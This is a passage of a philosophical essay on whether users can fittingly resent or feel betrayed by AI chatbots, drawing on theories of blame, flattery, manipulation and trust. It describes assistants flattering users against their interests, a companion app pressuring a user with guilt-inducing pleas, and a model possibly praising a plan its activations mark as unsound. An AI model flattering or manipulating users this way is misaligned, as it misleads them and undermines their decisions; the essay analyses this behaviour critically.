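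Even if Gogoshin were right, the account would lend little support to users' resentment of a chatbot. Blame shapes people because they are sensitive to it and remember it. A user who scolds a chatbot may get an apology, but the scolding does not by itself change the trained model, which will be just as likely to flatter the next user. The company might later use the conversation for training, but then its engineers would be shaping the model.

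### Psychopaths and thermostats

Gary Watson and Stephen Darwall, two philosophers who developed Strawson's ideas, think of blame as a kind of address. Someone who resents you is at least implicitly making a demand of you, and it makes sense to address a demand only to a being that can recognise it. If Watson and Darwall are right, a being that cannot recognise demands, such as a wasp, is not a fitting target of resentment, however much damage it does.

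Psychopaths make this view controversial. A psychopathic swindler might empty a widow's bank account and be sincerely puzzled when she confronts him. He knows that people call it wrong, as a tourist knows that the locals take off their shoes indoors, but the wrongness means nothing to him. On the address view, the widow's resentment is out of place because he cannot take up her demand, though she can still fear him, despise him or have him locked up.

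Matthew Talbert replies that disregard is enough to make resentment fitting. The swindler understood that the money was the widow's and that losing it would hurt her, but he did not treat this as a reason to stop. His disregard shows contempt, even if nobody could ever have persuaded him that swindling her was wrong. Talbert's view seems stronger, because the widow resents being treated as though she did not count, and the swindler did treat her that way.

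The address view also has some difficulty explaining resentment of the dead. A woman who learns at her father's funeral that he gambled away her university fund can resent him, although he will never answer for it. Defenders of the view can reply that he was able to answer when he spent the money, but this reply doesn't work for the swindler, who was never able to answer.

It is also unclear which capacities psychopaths lack. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, notes that they may understand moral concepts and apply them correctly, but choose not to act on them or lack the motivation to. In that case they are bad moral agents. Or they may not be moral agents at all, because they fail more broadly to govern themselves rationally. The swindler would be a much better target for resentment if he were a bad moral agent, and Watson and Darwall might then agree with Talbert about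 him.

If disregard is enough, premise 2 is too strong. A weaker version would require only that a being can treat someone's interests as counting or not counting, as the swindler can. To disregard something is to leave it out of account when one could have taken it into account. If a thermostat fails and a family's pipes freeze, it has shown no regard for the family, but it has not disregarded them, because it could not have taken their interests into account.

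In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, Ho imagines that Jane falls on some stairs and is in pain, though not seriously hurt. Charlie, a stranger, sees her and walks away. He may have had no duty to help, but Ho thinks Jane has reason to resent his indifference, because they are both participants in human relationships and she can expect some concern from him. Ho argues that robots that are not persons do not share the reasons that these relationships give people. If so, Jane would have nothing to resent if a delivery robot had rolled past her instead. The robot could still have a moral fault in Ho's sense, since Ho says this of a robot that fails to save a drowning child. So a machine can fail to do what morality requires without being a fitting target of resentment.

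A flattering assistant is more complicated than a thermostat because it has to detect what the baker hopes to hear. She hoped to hear that the plan was good, but it was in her interest to learn that it was not. A system could be sensitive to her hopes without registering her interests at all. If the assistant never took her interests into account in any way, it lacks regard for her in the same way that the thermostat lacks regard for the family, however attentive its replies sound. Talbert's swindler is different because he knew what the widow stood to lose and discounted it.

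### Whether regard requires consciousness

Many people would defend premise 3 by saying that chatbots feel nothing. That is hard to establish, and some philosophers deny that it would settle the matter. Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, argues that functionally sophisticated AI might be an appropriate object of reactive attitudes such as love even without consciousness. Antill is mainly concerned with future AI, though the argument also bears on debates about current systems. But something can be a fitting object of love without being a fitting object of resentment, as a newborn baby is when it cries at night. Someone who accepted that a machine could be worth loving would need a further argument to show that it could be accountable.

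Semler's argument is more directly relevant because it concerns moral agents, which Semler defines roughly as beings that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what they do. Semler accepts that moral agents need access consciousness, which is the availability of information to memory, reasoning and other mental systems. Semler then asks whether a team could in principle build a moral agent without phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, such as the way pain hurts, and considers four capacities the agent would need.

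The agent would have to act on beliefs, desires and intentions. Believing that Switzerland is a country does not feel like anything, but a traveller acts on that belief when she packs her passport for Zurich. The agent would also need moral concepts. Semler argues that someone can know what disloyalty is, and avoid it, before any friend has betrayed them. To respond to moral reasons, the agent would have to notice, for example, that a short cut would injure a bystander, count this against taking it, and be able to choose differently if the facts changed. It would also have to understand why actions are wrong well enough to explain this and apply the explanation to new cases. Semler thinks feelings help people do all of this but are not strictly necessary for any of it.

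One objection is that the people in these examples have some feelings, even if they have never had the one in question. A person who has never been a refugee may understand why it is bad to be one only because she has been frightened or homesick. Semler replies that such extrapolation is less useful than it seems, since ordinary sadness does not teach anyone what depression is like. Semler also admits that the conclusion is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness.

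Semler says that simple chatbots still do not qualify as moral agents, so the argument gives users little support for resenting them. The most capable assistants of 2026 are harder to classify because they can explain very well why it is wrong to flatter someone who is about to invest her savings. But Semler also requires that moral reasons guide what an agent does. An assistant that can write a good essay on honesty and then calls the baker's forecast realistic did not act on those reasons on that occasion, though it may still be able to. Human advisers often fail to act on principles they can explain, and we do not infer from one such failure that they cannot act on them.

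Philosophers who consider feelings central to responsibility reject this approach. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, criticises an argument by Neil Levy about philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that function exactly like people but feel nothing. Levy reasoned that zombies can do everything people can do, including deliberating and controlling themselves. Since people can do whatever moral responsibility requires, zombies can too, so responsibility does not require feelings. Madva replies that Levy's first step assumes the point at issue. Zombies cannot feel gratitude, resentment or the sting of blame, and a follower of Strawson will think that being a responsible member of a moral community partly consists in being able to feel such things. Madva also argues that zombies cannot care about other people's good or ill will, and have none of their own for others to care about.

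Madva finds it absurd to blame someone wholeheartedly while knowing for certain that they cannot feel anything in response. This is less persuasive for resentment, which a person can keep private. The woman at the funeral knows that her father will feel nothing, but that does not make her resentment less accurate. Madva's claim about the will is a stronger objection to the angry user's resentment. The woman's father had feelings when he gambled the money away, whereas a zombie never has any. If good will must involve feelings at least some of the time, then a system without feelings has neither good will nor ill will, and resentment cannot fit it however well it reasons.

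Semler would say that what matters is giving other people's interests their proper weight, and that feelings are one way people do this. A neutral test for deciding between these views is hard to find. Madva suspects as much, and says that debates about the moral importance of consciousness tend to end in conflicting intuitions.

Premise 3 does not depend entirely on that dispute. Even if regard requires no feelings, it requires the system to give some weight to the user's interests. Researchers can investigate whether the system does so without first settling what consciousness is or which beings have it.

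### Looking inside the model

The baker's test with the supposed rival's plan showed that her assistant could detect the flaw in the forecast, but not what happened inside the assistant while it was praising her. The assistant may have written the sort of thing people write to hopeful owners without ever assessing the forecast. Or it may have judged the forecast hopeless and called it realistic anyway.

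Researchers can investigate this by examining a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a text. They can train a probe, a small separate program, to predict from the activations whether a statement in the text is true. Suppose they trained a probe on several hundred business forecasts, some sound and some unsound, and ran it while the assistant was telling the baker that her forecast was realistic. If the probe classified the forecast as unsound, the model's activations contained evidence against the forecast while the model was calling it realistic.

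A probe can also detect information that the model does not use, just as a historian can find a warning in a ministry's files that no minister read. Researchers could check for this by altering the relevant activations and seeing whether the model's answer changes. The poem would be harder to study this way, because there is no agreed list of good and bad elegies to train the probe on.

If the model did detect the flaw and praised the forecast anyway, nobody could excuse it by saying it lacked the information. The baker would have excellent grounds for resenting the man at the bank if she found that he had written "hopeless" in his notebook a minute before he told her the plan was exceptional. But the notebook would give her those grounds only because she can assume that he knew what savings are, knew that losing them would hurt her, and could have let that stop him. All of this is in doubt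 for the model. A faulty spelling checker might store the correct spelling of a word and display the wrong one, and no writer would think it had treated her with contempt.

Looking for information in the model about the baker herself would be more revealing. The model would be acting rather like a weak-willed adviser if it represented that she might lose her savings, and this made a candid answer more likely, but her evident wish for praise then outweighed it. That would be much better evidence of disregard than finding that the model had detected a bad forecast. Semler might count it as the beginning of a response to moral reasons, while Madva would still want to know whether the system could feel anything.

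A probe that found nothing would also be hard to interpret, because the probe might be poor or the model might not have assessed the forecast. A human adviser who praised a plan without checking it would be negligent, and the baker could fittingly resent him for that. But negligence is a failure to take care that one could have taken, so the assistant could be negligent only if it was capable of taking care.

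### When resentment of a system would fit

The baker's resentment of the assistant would be fitting only if the assistant represented her as someone whose life can go better or worse, treated this as a reason to be candid, and gave that reason too little weight when it praised her plan. On Talbert's view, this might be enough. Watson and Darwall would also require the assistant to be able to respond to her complaint by recognising that she had a claim to better treatment and changing its conduct for that reason. Producing an apology would not be enough. Madva would add that the assistant must be capable of feeling.

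Testers could check part of this without examining the model's internals. They could submit the baker's plan several times as a hopeful owner, changing only what she stands to lose. The plan could be a class exercise, or she could be risking £500 or the whole £40,000. Warnings that became firmer as the stakes rose would be some evidence that her interests affected the answer, while equal praise in every version would be evidence that they did not. Firmer warnings would not prove that the assistant had regard for her, because a model could learn to imitate cautious financial writing, in which warnings also become firmer as the sums grow.

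Either result on such tests would weaken part of the case for resenting the system. A system that did well would rarely flatter people who had a lot to lose, so there would be less to resent. One that praised everyone's plans regardless of the stakes would cause more harm, but there would be less reason to think it capable of regard. When people fail to show regard, the rest of their lives usually provides evidence that they are capable of it. A system might one day provide similar evidence, for instance if it had been careful with thousands of users' savings and then misled one of them to please her.

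The baker's resentment of the assistant is probably unfitting on the evidence she has, because her test did not show that the danger to her savings influenced the answer. Better evidence or a different model could change this conclusion, since premise 3 is about present systems.

The possibility that an assistant has regard for people is not enough to make even a little resentment of it fitting. Mild resentment can fit someone who is only partly responsible. A father may be slightly hurt when his ten-year-old praises his cooking and then asks for money, because she does have some regard for him and could have shown more. But a small chance that a system is capable of regard is not the same as a small capacity for regard. If the assistant has no such capacity, even mild resentment of it is mistaken.

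In the goodbye example, it matters where the plea came from. A programmer may have written "I need you!" and set the app to display it whenever anyone says goodnight. The app would then have no more to do with the sentiment than a birthday card has with its greeting. Or a language model may have composed the plea while playing a devoted partner, and devoted partners in fiction often say such things.

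In that case, the woman may be angry with the character. He does treat her badly, since he tries to make her feel guilty for wanting to go to bed. Her anger may fit him as a theatre audience's loathing fits Iago. But a model can write a selfish character without being selfish, as Shakespeare did. Her resentment would fit the program only if the program itself took her wish to sleep into account and gave it too little weight.

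If the plea were true and the app needed her company, she could resent it for pressuring her, as people sometimes resent a needy friend, but she would also have some reason to feel sorry for it.

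## Whether flattery or pressure that no one intended can be an insult

An AI assistant incapable of regard for anyone might still produce words that insult the reader. People often insult one another by accident, so the lack of a bad intention does not rule out an insult. The poem is the best test case, because the retired man lost nothing from the praise.

### What is wrong with a human flatterer

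Modern moral philosophers have written little about flattery. Eylon and Heyd (2008), in *Flattery*, suggest that theories concerned with harm and rights treat it as just another kind of deception. Eylon and Heyd define flattery as excessive praise meant to win the recipient's favour. Its purpose matters more than its wording. For example, listing a scholar's degrees is appropriate when introducing her public lecture, but it can be flattery at a private dinner.

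They compare flattery with bribery. Unlike gold coins used as a bribe, a compliment loses its value when someone uses it to flatter. A flatterer would praise a poem whether or not it was good, so his praise is no evidence that the poem is good, even if the praise is true.

Praise can be worthless in this way even when no mind produced it. Eylon and Heyd note that flatterers who are unaware of their own reasons are also unreliable. The retired man's assistant praised the elegy in almost the same sentences it used for a limerick about a hedge, so its praise was worthless as a compliment. But a bathroom scale stuck at sixty kilos also gives worthless readings, and it doesn't insult anyone. Worthless praise can explain why he is disappointed, but not why he should resent anyone.

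Plutarch, who wrote around 100 AD, suggests ways to test a suspected flatterer in *How to know a flatterer from a friend* (available in translation from the Perseus digital library). You can pretend to change your mind and see whether he changes his too, or make senseless corrections to his writing and see whether he calls them excellent. The baker and the retired man ran much the same kind of test. Plutarch also describes how a flatterer tells an amateur poet that the flatterer's own verse isn't bad but the poet's is in a different class. An assistant that told the retired man it could never write anything so moving would be doing the same.

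Plutarch complains that the flatterer has no character of his own and, like a mirror, only reflects other people's feelings. This description seems to fit a language model better than a Greek courtier. But it is a criticism of the courtier because he, unlike a mirror, could have formed an opinion and given it honestly.

Flatterers also hide their motives. In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle reserves the word "flatterer" for someone who is pleasant in order to gain money or what money buys, and calls someone who is too pleasant without an ulterior motive obsequious. Eylon and Heyd think that obsequious people also have a motive, which is to win attention and friendship from someone above them, though they may not fully realise it. A person must have a motive to hide it, even from themselves. Du and colleagues say that AI systems have no self-interest in the conventional sense. If they are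 right, the assistant had no such self-interested motive to hide.

A manipulative flatterer also uses the other person. He learns what someone is vain about or longs for and exploits it for his own ends. If a neighbour had praised the elegy because he wanted to borrow the retired man's car, he would have used the man's grief for his brother to get it. The man would have good reason to resent him, but that reason depends on the neighbour having an end to pursue.

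Flattery can be insulting even when the flatterer wants nothing from it, because it may treat the other person as unable to bear the truth. Plutarch compares a friend to a doctor, who prescribes saffron when it will help and foul-smelling drugs when they will help more. Someone who only offers saffron may have decided that the patient could not cope with anything else. Suppose the retired man's niece calls his poem a masterpiece because she thinks he could not bear to hear that it was ordinary. She means well, but he could reasonably be insulted by her low opinion of him. Eylon and Heyd regard tact, which leaves some things unsaid to spare a person embarrassment, as a form of respect. The niece could have been tactful by saying that she was glad he had written about his brother.

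AI systems can behave like the niece. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 31 people discuss three moral dilemmas with an AI that agreed with them, withheld any challenge, or responded neutrally. The agreeable and unchallenging replies made people more confident in their decisions but less open-minded, and the participants felt supported but found the conversations unproductive. The neutral replies were uncomfortable at first but helped them think more flexibly. So people could cope with replies that did not simply support them. An AI that withholds all challenge behaves as if they could not, but this does not mean it has a low opinion of them. The niece's praise is insulting because of her opinion of her uncle, whereas the assistant may have no opinion of him.

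The retired man feels foolish as well as angry. Eylon and Heyd say that people feel stupid or angry when they discover they have fallen for a fraud, but embarrassed and ashamed when they discover they were impressed by flattery. His embarrassment, unlike his resentment, makes sense whatever the assistant is, because he is embarrassed that he believed the praise.

### Slights that nobody planned

In his *Rhetoric*, Aristotle defines anger as a painful impulse to take revenge for an unjustified slight. To slight something is to actively hold the opinion that it is obviously unimportant. He adds that slighting is voluntary, so we feel calm towards people who hurt us involuntarily or who meant to do the opposite. This seems to rule out unintended slights.

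But Aristotle also says that we get angry when people forget our names, and when friends fail to notice what we need. Hardly anyone forgets a name on purpose. Being forgotten stings because people tend to remember what matters to them, and Aristotle says that neglect is a slight. So it seems that someone can insult a person by neglecting them, even without intending to.

Suppose a bank is still writing to a widow's late husband three months after she told a clerk that he had died. Nobody at the bank planned to hurt her, but somebody could have corrected the record, and she may reasonably feel slighted. If a letter with the same wording had been posted before he died and then lost in the mail for three months, it would upset her just as much without slighting her.

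The praise the retired man received could be insulting in the way the bank's letter is, but only if someone neglected him, and present systems probably can't neglect anyone. The idea of an unintended insult therefore makes it easier to resent careless people, but does little to justify resenting a system.

### The message in a wrong

Some philosophers think that resentment responds to the message a wrong conveys. In *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton, Jeffrie Murphy argues that wrongs hurt partly because they communicate, roughly, that the wrongdoer matters and the victim does not. Hampton, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the feelings involved in resentment as signifying protest against the action.

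In *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness*, Hieronymi (2001) also understands resentment as protest. A victim who resents a wrong is committed to three judgments: that the act was a serious wrong, that the wrongdoer is a member of the moral community who can be expected to do better, and that the victim ought not to be wronged. Hieronymi asks how a victim can forgive without giving up any of these. A woman who stops resenting a friend because "you really can't expect any better of her" has lowered the friend's standing rather than forgiven her. On Hieronymi's account, a past wrong that nobody has repudiated leaves in place the claim that it is acceptable to treat the victim this way, and the victim's resentment protests that claim.

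On this view, the sender of the message still matters. If the assistant is not the kind of thing the retired man can expect better from, the second judgment is false of it. When he shrugs and says it is only software, he has not forgiven the assistant, just as the woman has not forgiven her friend. But he is probably right about the assistant, while she may be unfair to her friend.

Generated text can still, in one sense, carry an insulting message that nobody meant. If a parrot has learned to say "You're fat" from its previous owner, a visitor will understand the rude sentence. She may be hurt, especially if she has been worrying about her weight, but it would be silly to resent the parrot.

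The retired man's case for having been insulted is weaker than the visitor's in one respect, because nothing he read was rude. Calling a poem one of the finest elegies in English is an enormous compliment. The insult would be the suggestion that he will believe any praise, which appears nowhere in the text. He can infer it only from someone's willingness to tell him such a thing, so if nobody was willing, he has no grounds for the inference.

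The retired man's complaint gets no support from the view that an insult, like a libel, depends on how a reasonable person would take the words and not on what the writer intended. A reasonable person who read the assistant's reply would have taken it as a compliment, as he did for a week. It came to seem insulting only when he found out how readily the assistant produced such praise, so his complaint is about how the words came to reach him.

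A better reply is that arrangements can carry messages too. Suppose a town hall has steps at its entrance and no ramp. Wheelchair users may take this to mean that the council did not think they mattered, even though the architect never intended to communicate that. If there was a ramp until a flood washed it away last night, the steps carry no such message. But if the council still has not replaced the ramp a year later, they do, because the council has had time to act.

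An assistant that praises every poem could likewise convey that the people who release it are content for users to receive meaningless praise. This may be the sort of standing claim that Hieronymi thinks resentment protests against. But the claim would be the makers', not the assistant's, just as the message of the steps is the council's. Whether the makers have made such a claim depends on what they knew and what they could have done.

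### Manipulation without a manipulator

The goodbye differs from the poem because flattery usually stops working once its target recognises it, while pressure can still work. A person can know that a plea is meant to make her feel guilty and feel guilty anyway. The words of the plea are also objectionable in themselves. "Please don't leave, I need you!" presents the woman as owing someone her company, and "You're leaving already?" invites her to justify going to bed.

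Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, discuss a similar line from a customer service bot, which acknowledges that the customer would prefer a human and asks why they don't try talking to it first. They say this could be mere cajoling, or the bot could appear to insist on a justification, as if it had the standing to demand one, which it lacks. So if words could be insulting with nobody behind them, the goodbye would be a better example than the poem.

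We might naturally call the app's plea manipulative, as De Freitas and colleagues called similar pleas when they audited real companion apps. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intention. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to make other people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of standards the manipulators accept. A husband manipulates his wife if he tries to make her feel guilty for going out when he knows she has done nothing wrong. He is not manipulating her if he sincerely believes, even mistakenly, that she has broken a promise to their children and tells her so. On this account, an app could be a manipulator only if it had a view about when people ought to feel guilty and aimed to make them feel guilty when they ought not to.

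Other accounts of manipulation don't require conscious intent. Kate Manne (2014) describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to inattentive relatives. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan may be manipulating them without consciously intending to. But Joan is still a person with wants, and the example is convincing partly because we can guess what they are.

Michael Klenk treats manipulation as a kind of carelessness or indifference. His manipulator aims to influence someone but does not care whether the method reveals good reasons to them. A salesman who will use facts or a sob story, whichever sells more mattresses, would count as a manipulator even if he never meant to mislead anyone. Klenk's account therefore requires an aim to influence, but not an intention to deceive or to get around someone's reason. *Manipulative Machines* (2022), by Jessica Pepp and colleagues,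 defends a way of speaking on which machines can be manipulative themselves, as opposed to being tools that people use to manipulate one another.

There is a good case for calling a message manipulative even if no one intended it to be. The app's supposed need gives the woman no reason to stay awake, and the plea would have been just as likely to appear if she had an early shift at a hospital. If someone tells her that the message is manipulative, she may stop treating her guilt as a sign that she has done something wrong. She can learn that the message is manipulative without knowing whether anyone intended the plea.

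But calling the plea manipulative in this sense does not show that she can fittingly resent the app. A casino with no clocks or windows may be manipulative too, since gamblers there easily lose track of time. A gambler who understands this might resent the owners, but he would have no reason to resent the building.

Klenk's account does not close this gap, because it gives the woman no new reason to resent the app. Indifference to a person sounds like something one resents, but the word covers both a swindler who empties a widow's bank account and a thermostat that lets a family's pipes freeze. If manipulation requires the swindler's kind, we need to know whether the app can take people's interests into account before we can call it manipulative. If the thermostat's kind is enough, the app may well be manipulative, but in a sense that also covers a casino's carpet.

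### Whether resenting a chatbot is undignified

A user who resents a chatbot may be demeaning himself as well as making a mistake, if van der Rijt and colleagues are right about dignity. They follow Darwall in connecting dignity with the authority to make claims on other people. If a man is standing on your foot, you can demand that he move without having to convince him that the world would be better if he did. In doing so, you assert your own authority and treat him as someone who can recognise it. This recognition has to be mutual, and granting someone authority over you when they grant you none in return is submission.

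Van der Rijt and colleagues illustrate this with Incitatus, the horse that Caligula supposedly wanted to make a consul. The senators would have had to treat his "opinions" and "advice" with respect, although the horse could not respect them or even understand what respect was. They argue that people who treat a chatbot as a moral partner are in a similar position, except that a chatbot's replies, unlike the horse's behaviour, can look like recognition. On their view, asking a chatbot for the weather in Oslo is harmless, but asking it to rearrange a working week without neglecting one's family is already doubtful, because this presupposes that it can judge what counts as neglect. Asking it for advice, as the baker did, is worse, and treating it as a friend or partner is worst.

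Their argument also implies that the chatbot itself did not offend anyone's dignity. They note the widely held view that only members of the moral community can do that. This has a harsh implication for the retired man, who wanted an opinion on a poem about his brother. If his dignity suffered, the fault lies with him for treating the assistant as a judge of poetry, or with the people who encouraged him to.

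The argument seems to extend to resentment. Watson and Darwall think that resenting someone involves addressing a demand to them. If they are right, the retired man treats the assistant as a fellow member of the moral community when he resents it. The assistant cannot return that recognition, so his resentment would itself be a lapse of self-respect, even if he feels that he is standing up for himself.

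This is partly right but overstated. Van der Rijt and colleagues' clearest examples involve people who put something else above themselves, such as a pet owner who gives up saving for retirement to buy luxury pet food. The retired man thinks the assistant should have met his demand for honesty, so he is not deferring to its wishes. Van der Rijt and colleagues could answer that even a demand grants the other party a standing it lacks, so a senator who argued furiously with Incitatus about the horse's vote would be treating that vote as real. That seems right, but the senator would be ridiculous without being servile.

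Mistaking what one is dealing with is not always degrading. A shopper who bumps into a mannequin and apologises to it may be embarrassed, but she has not degraded herself. Van der Rijt and colleagues themselves think it harmless to thank a toaster as a joke, but demeaning if someone insists that you thank it and sound sincere. Someone who swears at a chatbot and then laughs at himself is more like the person joking with the toaster. A user who spends a week demanding that a chatbot admit it betrayed him has let its replies matter far more, and the worry about self-respect is more serious in his case.

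Van der Rijt and colleagues also say that self-respect requires people to stand up for themselves when others disrespect them. The retired man's anger includes the third of Hieronymi's judgments, that he ought not to be wronged. That judgment is not undignified, and he can keep it while recognizing that the assistant may be the wrong target. If it is the wrong target, resenting it is unfitting, whether or not doing so is undignified.

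The dignity argument is more convincing when applied to what the woman in the goodbye example did before she got angry. She spent half an hour apologising to an app for wanting to go to bed, treating its plea as a claim she had to answer. If the app could not recognise any claim of hers in return, apologising to it was a much clearer lapse of self-respect than her fury the next morning.

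## Whether a user can be betrayed by an AI system or by its maker

Allan Brooks felt betrayed as well as angry. Betrayal, unlike resentment, presupposes trust, so his feeling betrayed is fitting only if he trusted someone or something that then let him down in the way betrayal requires. Whether a chatbot could have let him down in that way depends on what trust is.

### Trust and reliance

Annette Baier, whose 1986 article "Trust and Antitrust" started much of the modern discussion, distinguished trust from reliance with a story about Immanuel Kant. He took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours supposedly told the time by it. If he had stayed indoors one day, they might have been late, but he would not have betrayed them, because they relied on his habits, not on his concern for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, we can rely on an alarm clock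 in the same way, and we are at most disappointed when it breaks.

Richard Holton took a similar view of machines. Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, quotes his remark that we feel betrayed when people fail us, not just disappointed "as we would if a machine let us down". Holton thought that we trust someone when we rely on them and treat them as a person who is responsible for what they do, which includes being ready to feel betrayed. Brooks seems to have treated ChatGPT in much this way, so Holton's account helps explain why he felt betrayed. But critics object that it does not show what would justify the feeling.

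In *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security*, Kirton distinguishes feeling betrayed from being betrayed. He discusses a navy veteran whose ship had sunk. The rescuers took the officers out of their lifeboats first, as procedure required, and left the enlisted men clinging to a raft for another six or seven hours. Some of the men drowned. The veteran knew the procedure but still felt betrayed by his own side. Kirton thinks that people who trust want to matter to others for their own sake, and that the veteran had discovered how little he mattered. His feeling was genuine even if the rescuers, who did what they were committed to doing, did not betray him.

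The woman in the goodbye example might make a similar discovery. An app that tells her "I exist solely for you" encourages her to think she matters to it, and it would hurt to learn that she never did. Kirton's account explains the hurt, but we still have to ask whether anybody betrayed her.

### What the baker might have trusted

For Baier, to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill, and it is appropriate to feel betrayed if they act out of ill will, selfishness or indifference instead. If the baker had taken her plan to the man at the bank who hates disappointing people, she might have relied on him to care whether she lost her savings. He would have betrayed her by putting his own comfort first. The assistant probably had no goodwill to withhold. If she believed that it did, she is like a patient who treasures a birthday card from her dentist and then learns that a computer sends one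 to every patient. The patient was wrong to think that her dentist had remembered her, but the computer did not betray her.

Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting goodwill. The baker, too, may have wanted a competent opinion without caring whether the assistant wished her well.

Karen Jones's later account does not require goodwill. In her view, a trustworthy person treats the fact that you are counting on them to do something as a reason to do it. A neighbour who has agreed to feed your cat goes out in the rain because you are away and relying on her. Suppose the baker had told the assistant that £40,000 depended on its answer and that she was counting on it to be frank. If it had praised the forecast anyway, her reliance would apparently have made no difference. A blunter answer might show only that it had detected her wish for bluntness.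 Jones's account requires the assistant to be capable of treating the baker's dependence as a reason, and the baker had no evidence that it was.

Katherine Hawley thought that trust concerns commitments. She imagined someone who has come to rely on his partner to cook dinner. He can be grateful when there is dinner, but if his partner never made a commitment to cook, he has no grounds to feel betrayed when there isn't. On Hawley's account, to trust people to do something is to rely on them to do it in the belief that they have a commitment to do it and will meet it, and their motives do not matter.

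Hawley's account demands less of the assistant, which would not have to care about the baker or even notice that she was relying on it. But it would have to be capable of having a commitment. A satnav that sends a driver the wrong way has done its job badly, but it has not broken a commitment. Hawley allowed that people can acquire commitments from their roles, sometimes unwelcome ones, but people can understand what a role requires and decide whether to do it, and it is doubtful that the assistant can. A company can make commitments, and Hawley also wrote about trust in organisations, so her account makes the maker a more plausible betrayer than the assistant.

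On all three accounts, the assistant probably did not betray the baker, but she can reasonably feel more than disappointment in it. Nickel points out that a gambler who bet on heads has no right to be angry with a coin for landing tails, but might reasonably be annoyed with a coin that a vending machine refuses, because coins are supposed to work in vending machines. He thinks we can trust artefacts in the sense of feeling entitled to have them do what they are for. Anger makes sense when they fail, but a moral complaint is only fitting against somebody who had a duty. The baker can be angry with the assistant in the way a cook is angry with an oven that runs forty degrees cold, which is closer to frustration than to resentment.

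### Letting a machine into one's own thinking

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (not the Nguyen who led the study of mock jurors) thinks that we can trust objects in a stronger sense, and that they can betray us. He argues that one kind of trust consists in no longer questioning something. He does not reject the accounts that tie trust to goodwill, responsiveness or commitment, but thinks they describe other kinds.

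To trust a rope in this sense is to have "an attitude of not questioning" that it will hold. A climber with this attitude is disposed to accept straight away that the rope will hold, and to brush off questions about whether she should accept it. Strong enough evidence can still change her mind, and she can trust the rope more or less fully. A novice and an expert both rely on their ropes for their lives, but the novice keeps testing hers and reminding herself that modern ropes do not break, so she does not yet trust it. The expert no longer thinks about her rope and can attend to the rock.

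Nguyen noticed the difference in himself after another driver swerved across a country road and hit him head-on. He thought no worse of the average driver, and he relied on other drivers as much as before because he still had to use the roads. But he could no longer stop wondering about them.

People need this kind of trust because they cannot check everything. Nguyen acts on his memories without asking for proof. He and his wife keep a shared shopping list online, and whichever of them is in the shop buys what is on it. He calls this the integrative stance, in which we treat an outside source as though it were one of our own faculties. If the source fails, we feel alienated from something that had been working as part of us, and Nguyen counts this as a type of betrayal, or at least something close to it. Earthquake survivors sometimes say the ground betrayed them. Nguyen would be deeply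 annoyed if his bookshelf collapsed, but he reacts more sharply when his phone starts scrolling at random, because the phone is more a part of how he acts and thinks.

Nguyen does not claim that objects can betray us in exactly the way people can, or that simple objects are open to moral criticism. A man may reproach his memory when he forgets his sister's name, but he does not think it ought to feel guilty.

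Flattery fits this account well, in some ways better than ropes do. A climber knows at once when a rope snaps, but someone whose memory is failing may not know, because she would have to remember what she has forgotten. Flattery is more like failing memory. If an assistant tells the baker that she has excellent commercial judgment, she becomes more confident in the judgment she would need to doubt the praise. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who received approval became more certain that they had been right. The Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* similarly describes the risk as flattery that "changes the user" over long conversations in which the system keeps confirming what the user already thinks.

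Brooks repeatedly asked whether his mathematics was real, which may make him look like a counterexample, but he was asking ChatGPT, and he went on accepting its answers for weeks. Nguyen allows that people can raise doubts about a source and still trust it. His example is a memory researcher who studies how fallible memory is but never doubts what she had for breakfast.

Nguyen also warns that when we hand part of our thinking to a service such as Google Search, the company can alter it without our knowing. Suppose a user has found an assistant's criticism of her essays reliable for a year and has stopped checking it. If the company retrains the model and it becomes more flattering, she will go on accepting its verdicts without noticing anything wrong, and may think her essays have improved.

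The account is less convincing for people who have not let an assistant into their thinking in this way. We do not know whether the baker had used hers every day for years or was trying it for the first time. If it was her first time, she was more like the novice climber, and Nguyen's theory would not explain any betrayal she felt. The retired man believed the praise for a week without checking it, but he had presumably been judging his own poems for longer. The theory fits the goodbye worst, because the woman was not depending on the app's plea for anything. Pressure of this kind also has to overcome what the user wants, whereas flattery works because the user accepts it.

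Where Nguyen's account applies, one kind of felt betrayal is fitting, because the user is correct that something she had built into her own thinking has failed her. Telling the assistant that it had betrayed her and ought to be ashamed would be a different claim. Brooks may have felt both kinds of betrayal, and he could have been right about only one.

### Whether the betrayal is really the designers'

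Sanford Goldberg has a simpler explanation, which Nguyen reports and rejects. Goldberg thinks we can have morally loaded expectations of designed objects because we are willing to hold their designers to account. On this view, when a phone fails, its owner's sense of betrayal is really directed at the company that made it. Likewise, a baker who shouts at her AI assistant would really be angry at its maker.

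Nguyen gives two replies. First, many of the artefacts we trust, particularly those using machine learning, have grown beyond their makers' ability to understand or control them. Second, trusting an object is often separate from trusting its manufacturer. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope needs to know what has happened to it since she bought it, and the manufacturer's good intentions will not help her.

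A company can know that its model tends to flatter, even though nobody there wrote the page of praise or could have predicted its wording. The first reply seems to fit language models especially well for that reason, but users could still feel betrayed by a company that knew of the tendency. Similarly, a man who lets a half-trained dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, but parents who trusted him to keep it on a lead could feel betrayed by him, because he knew what the dog was like.

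The second reply works better for ropes than for most chatbots. A manufacturer loses control of a rope when it sells it, while a company that runs an assistant on its own computers can keep testing and changing it. But a long conversation has its own history, and after three weeks of excited exchanges with Brooks, ChatGPT might have evaluated his theory differently than it would have in a new conversation. A model that someone has downloaded and modified is even more like the old rope.

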